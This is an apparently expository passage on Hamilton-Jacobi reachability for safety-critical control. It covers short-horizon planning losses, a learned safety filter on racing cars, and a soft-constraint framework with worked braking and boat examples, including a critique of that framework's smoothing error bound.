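Short plans cause a different loss. Take the point that had to get around a disc of radius 1, from (−2, 0) towards (2, 0), in 4 seconds at speed 1, with a payoff of 1 plus its final distance from (2, 0). If it plans only a moment ahead and minimises its distance from the goal, it heads straight for the disc and then follows the edge. That route measures

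1 + 2π/3 + √3 ≈ 4.83,

compared with 4.51 for the best one. The point never enters the disc, but after 4 seconds it still has 0.83 to go instead of 0.51, so its payoff is 1.83 and V is 1.51. To recover V with short plans, the planner would have to score the end of each plan by V itself instead of by distance, and V is what we wanted to compute.

Feng and colleagues put a learned filter on a simulated racing car that receives the track as a 128 by 128 pixel image. In 50 runs on familiar tracks and on new ones, the car never crashed with the filter, but crashed in about half the runs without it. A small real car had no collisions in ten laps with the filter and three in the first lap without it. These results are good, but no crashes in 50 runs is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6 per cent.

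### When no strategy satisfies every constraint

From an infeasible state, V is infinite whatever Player 1 does, so it can't be used to choose an action. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) separates hard constraints, which Player 1 must always keep, from soft ones, which Player 1 may break for a total of at most Q seconds. A helicopter's engine limits are an example of soft constraints, since a pilot may have to exceed them briefly in a forced landing. Player 1 must also reach a target and satisfy the soft constraint on arrival.

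Suppose the braking vehicle is 30 m from a stop line, approaching at 20 m/s, and a wall stands 12 m beyond the line. The line is a soft constraint and the wall is a hard one. The target is to be back on the near side of the line and no longer moving towards it. As before, the vehicle can't stop in time against the worst disturbance. Under full braking, it crosses the line at 2 seconds, stops 10 m beyond it and returns to the line at 6 seconds. It never touches the wall, and the smallest sufficient budget is Q = 4 seconds.

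To find this budget, Mballo and colleagues add a variable z that starts at Q and falls at rate 1 while the soft constraint is broken. As with the ponds, the budget needed is the smallest starting z for which a value W is at most zero. If Q = 0, the game is the ordinary one with only hard constraints. If a budget as long as the whole game isn't enough, relaxing the soft constraint can't help.

Player 1 gives up the guarantee that the soft constraint holds at every moment. The budget limits how long a violation lasts but not how far it goes, so a second spent 10 m beyond the line uses as much of the budget as one spent 1 cm beyond it. Only a hard constraint, such as the wall, limits the distance.

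W can jump because z starts falling abruptly at the edge of the soft region. Mballo and colleagues smooth this by letting the rate at which z falls rise from 0 to 1 across a narrow band just outside the edge. The smoothed version undercounts violation time, so they tighten the condition on W by a bound on the error and state that the resulting set is always cautious. The printed bound is too small to guarantee this, because it uses the time spent in the band when Player 1 tries to keep that time short, and the strategy that reaches the target may need to spend longer there.

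For example, a boat with a top speed of 1 m/s has to cross a soft strip 1 m wide, which takes at least 1 second. With a band 0.1 m wide at each edge, the smoothed count of violation time is 0.9 seconds. The boat could also stay where it is and never enter the band, so the printed bound is zero. A budget of 0.95 seconds then passes the test, although the boat can't cross in that time. Starting the count slightly before the boat enters the strip would fix this, because the smoothed count would then overestimate the violation time.
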